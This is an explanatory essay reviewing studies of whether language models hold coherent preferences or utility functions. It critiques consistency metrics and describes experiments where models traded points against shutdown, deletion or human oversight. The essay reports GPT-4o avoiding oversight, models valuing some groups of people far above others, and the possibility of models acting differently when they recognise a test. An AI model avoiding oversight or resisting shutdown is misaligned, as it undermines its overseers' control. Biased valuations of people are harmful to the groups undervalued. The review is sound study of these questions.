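Some studies find large inconsistencies partly because their methods would also count a coherent model as inconsistent. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared what models said about 23 general principles with what they chose in specific scenarios. The share of answers favouring a principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it usually stayed neutral on the general questions.

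In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but refused to swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a deviation from the principle. But a single utility function fits all three answers if it makes killing someone three times as bad as letting someone die. Swerving into one person is then better than letting five die (3 against 5), and swerving into two is worse (6 against 5).

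The measure can also make random answers look consistent. If a coin flipper answered ten general questions and ten specific ones, the two rates would differ by about 0.18 on average, half the figure for GPT-4.1. Another objection, from Wang and colleagues, is that both halves of the comparison are hypothetical, so neither shows what a model does when its choice has consequences.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested trade-offs that might matter to an AI system. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, whose severity the researchers varied from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model made 50 choices at each level.

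Mikaelson and colleagues classed only five of the 48 combinations of model and scenario as coherent. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. The researchers conclude that the models lack unified preferences.

This doesn't follow for the 26 combinations with no trade-off. The prompt gave the models the goal of maximising points, and a model that cared only about points would always choose 3, regardless of the other consequences. In 14 of the 26, the model's choices didn't change between levels. A utility function fits such choices perfectly, but they provide no evidence that the model weighs anything against points.

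The criteria are also hard for a coherent but noisy model to meet, because they require its choice rate never to change direction as the downside grows. GPT-4o's rate changed by 90 percentage points as restrictions on its capabilities grew more severe, but the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the pattern was irregular. Even if the true rate had fallen smoothly along their fitted curve, sampling 50 choices per level would produce at least one reversal by chance more often than not.

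In a more informative part of the study, the models were told that this was the final round. Neither shutdown nor oversight could then cost them any more points, so a model that cared only about its score should have chosen 3 every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which suggests that it wasn't avoiding shutdown or deletion just to keep earning points, but GPT-4o began to avoid oversight at about half the previous level.

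### Why might preferences fail to carry over?

One explanation is that the question format creates the preference. A model that must pick between two outcomes will base its choice on something, such as how often people praise each outcome in its training text. That can produce a very consistent ranking that does not affect anything else the model does. Slama and colleagues consider a version of this explanation in which preferences are learned associations strong enough to order a list but too weak to affect performance.

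The other explanation is that the preferences are real but something else matters more in that setting. A professional translator may strongly prefer one client's cause to another's and still translate equally well for both. Developers train language models heavily to be helpful, so their tendency to do a task well could outweigh any preference about who benefits. A model might also doubt that the promised sponsor exists. On this view, the preferences could still affect behavior where the model has more discretion or less training in being helpful.

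Current evidence doesn't settle the question, but it limits both explanations. The ranking can't depend entirely on the forced-choice format, because it also predicts donation advice and refusals. If the models want the outcomes they rank highly, that desire has almost no effect on their writing, even though they write better when urged to try harder. The results are consistent with a ranking that models use when they have to evaluate options, but that gives them little or no incentive to bring about the ones they rate highly.

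Such a ranking can still do harm. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the incentive experiments, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists much more than Christians. A model with these preferences could give biased advice about whom to help, even if it never worked harder for one group than for another.

The second explanation also makes the claim harder to refute. If preferences predict behaviour, that counts as evidence for a utility function, but if they don't, someone can explain the failure by adding another term to the function, such as a strong desire to be helpful. To avoid this, a researcher should state in advance where the preferences should affect behaviour. For example, if helpfulness training suppresses them, they should have more effect on the same tasks in versions of a model with less of that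 training, a test Slama and colleagues suggest.

### Is choosing "as if" enough?

Many economists would say that having a utility function only means choosing as if one maximised it. Afriat's theorem does not describe what happens inside a consumer's head, and economists can use a fitted utility function to predict demand without knowing this. By this standard, it would be unfair to require more of a language model than of a human consumer.

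This is a reasonable definition, but the function still has to predict choices. Economists value fitted utility functions because they help predict choices at new prices. If a function fits a model's questionnaire answers but not its decisions under a slightly different prompt, then the model chooses as if it had that function only when answering the questionnaire. Predicting held-out answers to the same questionnaire, or extending the preferences to better and worse versions of an outcome, provides only partial evidence that the function predicts choices in other settings.

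Claims about an AI system's goals need more support than a passed test, because they cover what the system will do in situations that nobody has tested. Someone who warns that a model values its own survival means that it might resist being shut down, not just that it ranks shutdown low on a list. The case for such a claim gets stronger as a single fitted utility function predicts the model's behaviour in more settings. But researchers can't try every setting, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so evidence from inside the model is also useful.

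The as-if problem also applies to that evidence. A probe that predicts a model's preferences, like the ones Mazeika and colleagues trained, may detect only what an option is about. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the example of a model that prefers maths problems. A probe could predict its choices just by detecting maths. A researcher can test for this by changing the context so that the model prefers something else. The probe's scores should follow that change if it detects what the model values, but not if it detects only maths.

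Gilg and colleagues' probe fell in between. It partly tracked the change in preferences when the model played an "evil" persona, but it still predicted those preferences poorly.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the signal that a probe detects by altering that signal directly. If raising the internal score for one charity made the model choose it more often, recommend it to users and work harder for it, that would be strong evidence that a ranking guides the model's behaviour. If only the questionnaire answers changed, the score would explain only those answers.
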